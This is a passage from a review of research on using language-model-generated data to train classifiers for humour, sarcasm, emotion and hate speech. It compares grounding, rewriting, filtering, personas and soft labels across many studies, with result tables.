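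A fairer test of humour would take both classes from the same source. *Laughing Heads* (Peyrard, Borges and colleagues, 2021) used pairs of headlines from an online game in which players made a satirical headline look serious by changing as little as possible. In one pair, a city opening a new art jail became a city opening a new art museum. Even after training on thousands of human-made pairs, BERT was 64.5 per cent accurate on single headlines. When given both versions and asked to choose the funny one, it was 76.6 per cent accurate.

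These figures suggest that a large part of the 90 per cent scores on the sarcasm dataset comes from recognising the source. The exact share is unclear, because two headlines that differ by a minimal change also give the classifier fewer clues to genuine humour than two unrelated headlines would.

Source style can't explain the whole drop, because people labelled the Reddit comments and tweets in the emotion tasks one by one. Zero-shot data lowered scores by about 20 points on both tasks. Without humour and sarcasm, the average drop on the other four subjective tasks is 21.1 points, still nearly four times the drop on the less subjective ones.

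Over all ten tasks, the loss tends to be larger where workers agreed less, with a rank correlation of −0.70 between α and the loss. The link to subjectivity is less certain without humour and sarcasm, because the correlation weakens to −0.62, which could be chance with only eight tasks. Workers also agreed more about Reddit emotions than about film reviews, yet the loss was more than three times as large for Reddit emotions.

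### How well the proposed explanations hold up

Li, Zhu and colleagues argue that subjective labels cause trouble partly because a generator fails to capture the nuances of emotion and the range of perspectives in real language. Their evidence is the drop in Chamfer distance.

Experiments with real humour support the idea that a wider range of training data helps, but the effect is modest. Turgeman and colleagues kept the training set at 5,000 texts and drew it from one, two or three types of humour. Training on three types instead of one raised average accuracy on an unseen type by 1.9 points for Mistral and 4.1 points for Llama 2, though both models got slightly worse at recognising Reddit's "dad jokes". Baranov and colleagues conclude that diverse sources matter more than the number of examples. Training on 0.5 per cent of a large joke collection gave an F1 of 0.90 on that collection,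 and using all of it added just three points.

The second reason is that people usually decide the correct answers in the test set by majority vote, and the majority may have biases that a generator trained to stay neutral may not reproduce. This could apply to the emotion and irony tasks, where people labelled the texts, but not to the humour and sarcasm datasets, where the largest losses occurred, because nobody voted on those labels.

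A third possibility is that many generated texts didn't fit their labels. Li, Zhu and colleagues did not measure label accuracy, but they asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to classify the test texts directly. It scored 59.2 on humour, 61.1 on irony and 54.3 on tweet emotions. A model that can't recognise a label may not write good examples of it either. But when Baranov and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo classify a similar mixture of Reddit jokes and news sentences, it reached an F1 of 0.85, so the low humour score may reflect Li, Zhu and colleagues' prompt as much as the model's ability.

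Irony is the exception among the subjective tasks. Classifiers trained on few-shot synthetic data scored 9.3 points higher than those trained on real data, for both BERT and RoBERTa. Li, Zhu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that ironic tweets are a form of creative writing with few formal rules, which language models may write as well as people do. But humour is also creative writing, and there few-shot data did worse than real data by 10.1 points. Another possibility is that the generated tweets were clearer examples of irony than real ones, and so easier to learn from.

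### Newer generators

The study used GPT-3.5-Turbo because OpenAI had not yet opened GPT-4 to developers. The study's conclusions may not hold for later models, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the ten-task comparison with a newer generator. The 2025 systematic review *Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific Text Classification* still presents the 2023 result as the finding on this question.

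*Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (Alsadhan, 2026) is the closest later work. Six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, each wrote 1,000 tweets for each of ten categories such as anger, sarcasm and irony. The prompt told them not to name the emotion or use a direct synonym. Classifiers trained on human texts did poorly on the generated tweets, and vice versa. A separate classifier distinguished generated from human texts with an F1 above 0.95, but did worse after a paraphrasing tool reworded them.

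Alsadhan found in 2025 that newer models still wrote emotional tweets that differed from human ones. But the study did not include an objective task for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether emotion is harder to synthesize than, say, news topics. The human texts also came from several existing datasets, and classifiers trained on one human dataset often fail on another.

Two other studies tested synthetic emotion data on texts that people had labelled. In *Persona-Based Synthetic Data Generation Using Multi-Stage Conditioning with Large Language Models* (2025), a language model wrote 500 tweets for each of six emotions, using prompts that included personas and specific scenes. A classifier trained on these tweets did better than one trained on data from AttrPrompt, which assigns random attributes, but no synthetic dataset matched real data. The classifier trained on real data scored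 only about 0.57, which limited how large the gap could be.

*Multilingual Multi-Label Emotion Classification at Scale with Synthetic Data* (Borisov, 2026) describes emotion classifiers trained on more than a million synthetic texts in 23 languages, with prompts adapted to each culture and filters to remove near-copies and wrong labels. The best classifier had an F1 of 0.868 on held-out synthetic texts. On human-labelled English texts, it scored 0.534 for Reddit comments and 0.436 for tweets. Some of the drop comes from differences in the emotion labels, since the datasets share only some of them, and the shared ones may not mean quite the same thing in each.

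Borisov attributes most of the remaining gap to how the classifier turns its scores into labels. The classifier assigns every emotion that scores above a fixed cutoff, whereas the English classifiers it was compared with always choose exactly one. On six emotions in tweets, one of those classifiers had a higher F1 (0.557 against 0.467), but Borisov's was as good or better on three measures that need no cutoff. On a second comparison with seven emotions, it was better on only one of the three. The classifier may therefore rank emotions fairly well but still assign the wrong set. Borisov found that adjusting the cutoff barely helped, but tested this only on synthetic texts. A developer with a few hundred real labelled texts could check whether a different cutoff works better on those.

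Combining data from several language models may not remove the problem. In *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025), a simple classifier trained on such data matched or beat open models that classified the texts directly, on every task except sentiment. This fits the 2023 pattern, but one exception is too few to establish a trend, and the study did not rank its tasks by subjectivity.

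## Variety against realism in detecting sarcasm, irony and abuse

Variety and realism also conflict in data for detecting sarcasm and abuse. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Faithful Synthetic Data with Large Language Models*, measured variety and realism on one task, detecting sarcastic tweets.

### Five ways to write sarcastic tweets

Their tweets came from SemEval-2022, a competition for language-processing systems. Twitter users had supplied their own sarcastic tweets for it, so the labels record what the writer meant rather than what readers thought. The researchers discarded the labels of the training tweets, had ChatGPT write sarcastic and sincere texts, trained a small model called E5 on those texts, and tested it on real labelled tweets.

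To make the text as varied as possible, the researchers used a temperature of 1, no top-p filter, and penalties on words that had already appeared. They then ran a simple prompt 500 times, requesting ten texts each time. Three of them read hundreds of the results and could easily tell them from real tweets. The texts covered few topics, and their sarcasm was superficial, often opening with "Oh" or "Wow".

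Four other methods started from real tweets:

- *Grounding* showed ChatGPT a real tweet and asked for new texts with a similar meaning, some sarcastic and some sincere.
- *Rewriting* asked for sarcastic and sincere versions of the tweet itself.
- *Grounding with a taxonomy* had ChatGPT list the ways in which a text can be sarcastic, then rewrite the tweet in one of those ways.
- *Grounding with filtering* used a BERT classifier, trained to tell real text from synthetic text, to discard the grounded items that looked most synthetic.

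The last column of the table gives the share of each dataset that a detector of this kind took for real.

| Source of the training data | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Taken for real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Grounding | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Rewriting | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Grounding with a taxonomy | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Grounding with filtering | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
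| Real labelled tweets | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| No training: ChatGPT labels the test tweets | 0.60 | 0.59 | – |
| No training: always "not sarcastic" | 0.77 | 0.43 | – |

The paper's text and table differ on two baselines. The text gives an accuracy of 0.72 for always answering "not sarcastic" and a macro-F1 of 0.60 for ChatGPT's own labels. The figures here are from the table.

Always answering "not sarcastic" was more accurate than any trained classifier, so macro-F1 is a better measure than accuracy here. Grounding and rewriting each added 7 points to the simple prompt's score, closing more than half of the 12-point gap between the simple prompt and real data. The paper gives no error margins, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

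ChatGPT labelled the test tweets better (0.59) than any classifier trained on its synthetic data. A developer with a few thousand tweets to sort could therefore have ChatGPT label them directly. A trained classifier still makes sense for millions of tweets, because it costs far less to run. Veselovsky and colleagues suspect that E5 is too small to learn sarcasm well, and it reached only 0.60 even when trained on real labelled tweets.

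### Too much of the rare kinds

The taxonomy produced more believable text than plain grounding did, but a classifier trained on it performed worse. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest the reason is that the prompts gave every kind of sarcasm equal weight, whereas a few kinds probably account for most real sarcasm. This mismatch is a common risk of sampling attributes evenly.

Suppose four kinds of sarcasm make up 70, 20, 7 and 3 per cent of real sarcastic tweets. A developer generates 1,000 sarcastic examples, either in those proportions or with 250 of each kind. Suppose a classifier catches 40 per cent of the tweets of a given kind after training on 30 examples of it, 50 per cent after 70, 67 per cent after 200, 70 per cent after 250 and 80 per cent after 700.

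| Kind | Real share | Examples in the real mix | Caught | Examples in the even mix | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock praise | 70% | 700 | 80% | 250 | 70% |
| Exaggeration | 20% | 200 | 67% | 250 | 70% |
| Understatement | 7% | 70 | 50% | 250 | 70% |
| Rhetorical question | 3% | 30 | 40% | 250 | 70% |
| All real sarcastic tweets | 100% | 1,000 | 74% | 1,000 | 70% |

The even mix is more varied, with an effective number of 4 kinds against 2.4 for the real mix, but a detector trained on it catches less of the sarcasm that people write. On a test set with equal numbers of each kind, it would catch more, 70 per cent against 59.

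Veselovsky and colleagues propose weighting the kinds of sarcasm by how common they are, which again requires knowing their real shares. They didn't test this, so unequal shares remain a plausible explanation for the taxonomy's lower score. Another possible explanation is that forcing a tweet into an assigned kind of sarcasm sometimes produced text that wasn't sarcastic.

### Filtering for realism

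Filtering produced the dataset with by far the highest believability score, but the worst classifier. Veselovsky and colleagues acknowledge that this score is circular, because the filter and the score use the same criterion. For example, if a detector accepts 150 of 1,000 generated tweets and the developer deletes the other 850, the same detector will accept all the remaining tweets. The score rises from 15 to 100 per cent although no tweet has become more realistic.

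A classifier trained on the filtered data had an accuracy of only 0.27. Since 77 per cent of the test tweets were not sarcastic, the classifier must have labelled sincere tweets as sarcastic in at least half of all cases. This may be because the filter deleted more of the sincere texts than the sarcastic ones, leaving the classes unbalanced. The paper doesn't give the class balance after filtering, and it suggests that a better detector might help.

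Human judges avoid the circularity, but their results are also inconclusive. Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection*, mixed 125 real social media posts with 375 that language models had reworded. Two annotators with expertise in hate speech and machine-written text told them apart with 88 per cent accuracy; always answering "machine" would have scored 75 per cent. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, found that people took 59 per cent of the generated hate speech for human writing. The studies used different annotators and generators, so their results aren't directly comparable. In both, the generated text was useful for training classifiers, even though the experts in the first study could usually spot the reworded posts.

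### New texts and rewritten ones

For subjective labels, starting from a real text usually works at least as well as asking a model for a new one. *KoCoSa* (2024), which built a Korean dataset of sarcastic conversations, first asked GPT models to write a conversation ending in a sarcastic reply, but the conversations had almost the same theme. Adding a sarcastic reply to an existing conversation gave more variety, but the reply often didn't fit. Finally, the paper extracted the situation from a real conversation and had the model write a new conversation around it, which people then checked and labelled.

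Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025), in *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, compared rewriting real examples with generating new ones for emotion classification. They added examples of the five rarest emotions to GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments with 27 emotion labels. One of the five, grief, had only 75 comments. GPT models either wrote new sentences for an emotion, paraphrased real comments, or translated them into another language and back. Classifiers trained with either kind of rewritten comment did about as well as those trained with newly generated sentences, or better.

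The printed examples of new sentences suggest one reason. The prompt stated that the model need not name the emotion often, yet four of the six sample sentences for embarrassment contain the word "embarrassment". Reddit users rarely name their emotions so plainly, so a classifier may learn to rely on the word.

Radliński and colleagues also measured how far each rewritten comment moved from its original.

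| Method | Difference in words | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase by GPT-4 (one at a time) | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Translation and back by GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Translation and back by GPT-4 Turbo | 0.96 | 0.15 |

GPT-4 Turbo's rewrites look the most varied, but a similarity of 0.15 means that most of them had little to do with the original comment, and they may have lost its emotion label along with its meaning. A developer who judged by the first column alone would choose this failed method.

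Copying the rare comments also helped, though it added no variety. Using each one three times raised the average F1 on the five rare emotions from 0.21 to 0.33 for one of the two classifiers. Generated examples should therefore beat this baseline before anyone claims that they help a rare class, because part of the gain comes from balancing the classes.

Real texts of another kind can also supply variety. *Emo Pillars* (Shvets, 2025) gave the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model 2,000 plot summaries of films, books and television programmes from Wikipedia. For about 15 characters per plot, the model wrote things each character might say under different emotions, which produced 300,000 utterances in 28 classes.

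| Test of the RoBERTa classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| Synthetic utterances held back from training | 0.81 |
| Real Reddit comments (GoEmotions) | 0.28 |
| The same comments, after further training on GoEmotions | 0.55 |

The drop from 0.81 to 0.28 probably has more than one cause, since characters in film plots don't write like Reddit users and GoEmotions annotators often disagreed. But 0.28 is still better than the 0.13 and 0.22 that Shvets quotes for GPT-4 labelling the comments directly, which is the reverse of the result for sarcastic tweets. After further training on real comments, the classifier did better than earlier ones trained on real data alone, which had F1 scores of 0.46 to 0.49. The synthetic data was therefore more useful as a first stage of training than as a replacement for real data.

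In another experiment, Shvets had Mistral rewrite the utterances to make the emotions less explicit, for example changing "I'm really scared right now" to "I'm not sure what to do". A classifier trained on these subtler texts recognised subtle synthetic texts better but scored only 0.22 on the Reddit comments. It was trained on only about a third as many examples, which may explain some of the difference.

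The trade-off also appears in *SLURG* (2025), which generated online posts containing faulty arguments. With more annotated real examples in the prompt, the share of words that occurred only once rose from 0.76 to 0.85. Annotators found the marked faults more accurate but the posts less realistic.

### Rewording hateful posts

Casula and colleagues tested rewriting on a hate speech corpus of posts from Twitter, YouTube and Reddit, about 26 per cent of them hateful. Three open models each paraphrased about 30,000 training posts, and each paraphrase kept the label of the original post. In one version of the data, a classifier trained on the real posts filtered out paraphrases whose label seemed to have changed.

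The researchers trained RoBERTa on each dataset and tested it on posts from the same corpus, on tweets about topics such as Covid-19 and the 2020 US election, and on HateCheck, a set of short texts designed to expose weaknesses in hate speech detectors. The table gives macro-F1 for the paraphrases by Mixtral, one of the three models.

| Training data | Same corpus | Other tweets | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
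| Real posts | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Paraphrases | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Paraphrases, filtered | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Real posts and unfiltered paraphrases | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Training on paraphrases alone lowered the score on familiar posts by 6 points and raised it on unfamiliar ones by 18 and 28. Combining paraphrases with real posts kept the full score on familiar posts and much of the gain on unfamiliar ones. Casula and colleagues suggest that researchers often collect hate speech by searching for particular words, so a classifier learns to look for those words. Paraphrases contain fewer of them, so the classifier has to use other clues.

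That may be only part of the explanation. The other tweets are labelled for offensive content, a broader category than hate. Training on mildly worded paraphrases still labelled "hateful" may teach a classifier to flag milder language, which would improve its score on that test even if it learned nothing else.

Filtering removed nearly all of the benefit on unfamiliar texts. In Mixtral's data it cut the hateful share from 26 to 3 per cent, which means it deleted roughly nine in ten of the paraphrases labelled hateful. The filter had been trained on real posts, so it tended to keep texts that resembled them. Correcting the labels instead, as Chung and colleagues did with their varied text, would have kept the deleted texts.

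The two annotators read 3,000 paraphrases, half of them from hateful originals, and judged that the original label no longer fit almost half of the 3,000. Most of these had turned from hateful to harmless. Some went the other way, as when a sarcastic defence of people protecting their homes became a sincere statement that they were savage. A model that misses sarcasm can reverse the label while keeping the topic.

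More than a third of the paraphrases lost all mention of the group in the original post. Mentions of gender, race and sexuality were lost most often, and those of religion and disability less often. Over half of the posts that concerned several groups mentioned only one or none after paraphrasing. A detector trained on such data may therefore protect some groups less well than others.

Results vary a good deal between groups. In *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024), Casula added about 30,000 synthetic examples to 1,000 real posts and improved F1 by more than 10 per cent for hate speech about origin, religion and disability. A later version of that work, *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness* (2025), by Casula and Tonelli, found that simpler ways of altering text could help more than the strongest language models. Their earlier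 study, *Generation-Based Data Augmentation for Offensive Language Detection* (2023), had called the gains from generated data unreliable. For cyberbullying, *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026) still describes the evidence as mixed.

### What safety training keeps out of the data

Post-training teaches commercial models to avoid abusive language, which is desirable in an assistant but leaves gaps in the data they generate for training abuse detectors. In the study by Casula and colleagues, slurs disappeared from the words most typical of hateful texts, and words such as "individuals", "person" and "woman" replaced them. A model rewrote one insulting post as a request to "kindly halt this conduct". A detector trained on these texts could treat ordinary words for groups of people as signs of hate.

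The same tendency is useful for cleaning a dataset, and is a problem only when the labels mark offensive content. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, for example, used Gemini to remove offensive content from forum messages while keeping the messages varied.

Refusals make the gaps larger, and refusal rates differ greatly between models. Zhang, Yang and colleagues asked eight models for short monologues about 34 groups of people, in the voices of 2,285 personas. Each model received 155,380 requests, half for positive views and half for negative ones. The share of usable answers ranged from 12.3 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku to 99.2 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Even if all its usable answers were positive, Claude 3 Haiku must have declined at least three quarters of the requests for positive views, so refusals can also reduce the number of harmless examples.

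The three commercial models wrote 20 per cent of the usable texts but only about 5 per cent of the hateful ones. A dataset that pools several generators therefore gets most of its hateful texts, and their style, from the models with the fewest restrictions. Some refusals are also hard to spot. A second check found that a further 8.6 per cent of outputs contained disclaimers or replaced the requested monologue with general remarks about hate speech.

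Personas made the texts more varied. With GPT-4o mini, the average distance between outputs rose from 0.42 for direct requests to 0.58. Personas inferred from hateful forum posts led to hateful text more often than general-purpose personas did (21.3 against 6.8 per cent), but the text was less varied (0.51 against 0.62). A detector with 184 million parameters, trained on a balanced selection of 67,452 texts, averaged an F1 of about 0.78 on four outside test sets. That comparison didn't include a detector trained on texts from direct requests, so it's unclear how much the added variety contributed to the score.

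Removing refusals doesn't restore the variety of human abuse. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, used open models altered to no longer refuse. These models turned neutral sentences into toxic ones, and the resulting pairs were used to train other models to rewrite toxic text politely. A model trained on human-written pairs scored 0.481 on a combined measure of politeness, preserved meaning and fluency. Models trained on the synthetic pairs scored 0.43 to 0.46 when the neutral sentences came from the same source as the test data, and 0.32 to 0.36 when they came from film reviews.

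Pletenev and colleagues blame a narrow vocabulary. The human data contained 390 different insults, and the synthetic sets contained between 293 and 386. The synthetic sets also repeated a few words more often. The most common swear word appeared about 6,100 times in the human data and 15,400 times in the data from one Qwen model.

However, the number of different insults in the training data explains little by itself. Across the ten synthetic datasets, models trained on more varied insults failed to remove slightly more insults, but the correlation is only about 0.1. One set with 386 different insults, almost as many as the human data, led to 40 failures, while the set with 293 led to 37. Overuse of a few words may matter more, and so may the source of the sentences, since the film reviews did much worse.

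*ToxiGAN* (2026) suggests that even lightly moderated models such as Mistral pick up a bias towards politeness when they learn to follow instructions, which would explain why their data helped less on the hateful class. In *ToxiLab* (2024), several older open models wrote valid hate speech in at most 10 per cent of attempts, and one refused altogether. The texts that models did produce were often repetitive and blunt. Much real abuse is indirect, so a detector trained on blunt examples is likely to miss it.

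### Labels on which people disagree

Realism also applies to labels. Readers often disagree about abuse and emotion, and a synthetic dataset with one confident label per text hides this disagreement. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, of 0.27 for the emotions in GoEmotions and 0.46 for a well-known hate speech dataset. Cohen's κ can be read like Krippendorff's α.

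A *soft label* keeps the disagreement. If six of ten readers find a tweet sarcastic, its soft label *s* is 0.6, whereas a majority vote gives a hard label of 1. A classifier that assigns the tweet a probability *p* of being sarcastic then has the loss

$$L(p) = -s \log p - (1-s)\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at *p* = *s*. With the soft label, training pushes the classifier towards 0.6. With the hard label, it pushes towards certainty.

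Language models tend to produce labels with too little disagreement. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes that they usually agree with one another more than human annotators do. For the tweet above, ten randomly chosen readers would be unanimous less than 1 per cent of the time. If a model answers "sarcastic" with a probability of 0.95, ten separate answers will be unanimous about 60 per cent of the time. This is mode collapse in the labels, and collecting more answers from the same model doesn't correct it.

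In the hate speech data of Zhang, Yang and colleagues, the automatic labels were less reliable on texts that people disagreed about. Six models voted on each text, and a text counted as hateful if at least four agreed. Three people then labelled 400 texts. On the 281 texts where all three agreed, the models' label matched theirs 98 per cent of the time. Across all 400, it matched the human majority 87 per cent of the time. That leaves about 72 matches among the 119 disputed texts, or 61 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

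The soft labels in Shvets's emotion data describe the mixture of feelings that one model, Mistral, judged each utterance to express, not the range of readers' opinions. Mistral scored how strongly each utterance expressed emotions besides the intended one, and kept about three per utterance.

A developer can represent different readers by asking a model to label each text as a series of personas. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, gave four models descriptions of annotators' age, gender, race and similar traits and asked them to predict each person's rating. The table compares the average error of Llama 3.3 70B, the best model overall, with the error from always predicting the dataset's average rating.

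| Ratings of | Llama 3.3 as a persona | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive Reddit comments | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Polite emails | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Harmful chatbot conversations | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Doctors' communication with patients | 1.02 | 0.87 |
| Toxic comments | 0.93 | 1.05 |

On politeness and on doctors' communication, the personas were less accurate than a constant guess.

Xu and colleagues then added such ratings to real ones and trained a model to predict how individual annotators would rate a text. The synthetic ratings helped with offensive comments and harmful conversations, where people disagree a lot. They helped little with politeness and not at all with doctors' communication, where ratings depend on a patient's own experience of health care.

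Randomly chosen personas helped more than a set the researchers selected for its range of views. Half of the selected personas came from groups whose ratings were unusually far from the rest. Such a set may exaggerate disagreement, much as sampling evenly from a taxonomy overrepresents rare kinds of sarcasm.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) prompted four open models with examples instead of personas, asking them to reproduce annotators' disagreement about hateful and offensive language. They chose the examples by similarity to the text being judged, by how much annotators had disagreed about them, or by both. They conclude that language models still have difficulty capturing subjective judgement.

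Xu and colleagues advise using synthetic ratings sparingly, labelling them as synthetic, and never substituting them for the judgements of real, varied people. Even a small number of real ratings is useful for checking the synthetic ones. If five people label each of 100 texts, the developer can see whether the synthetic annotators disagree with each other as often as the people do.
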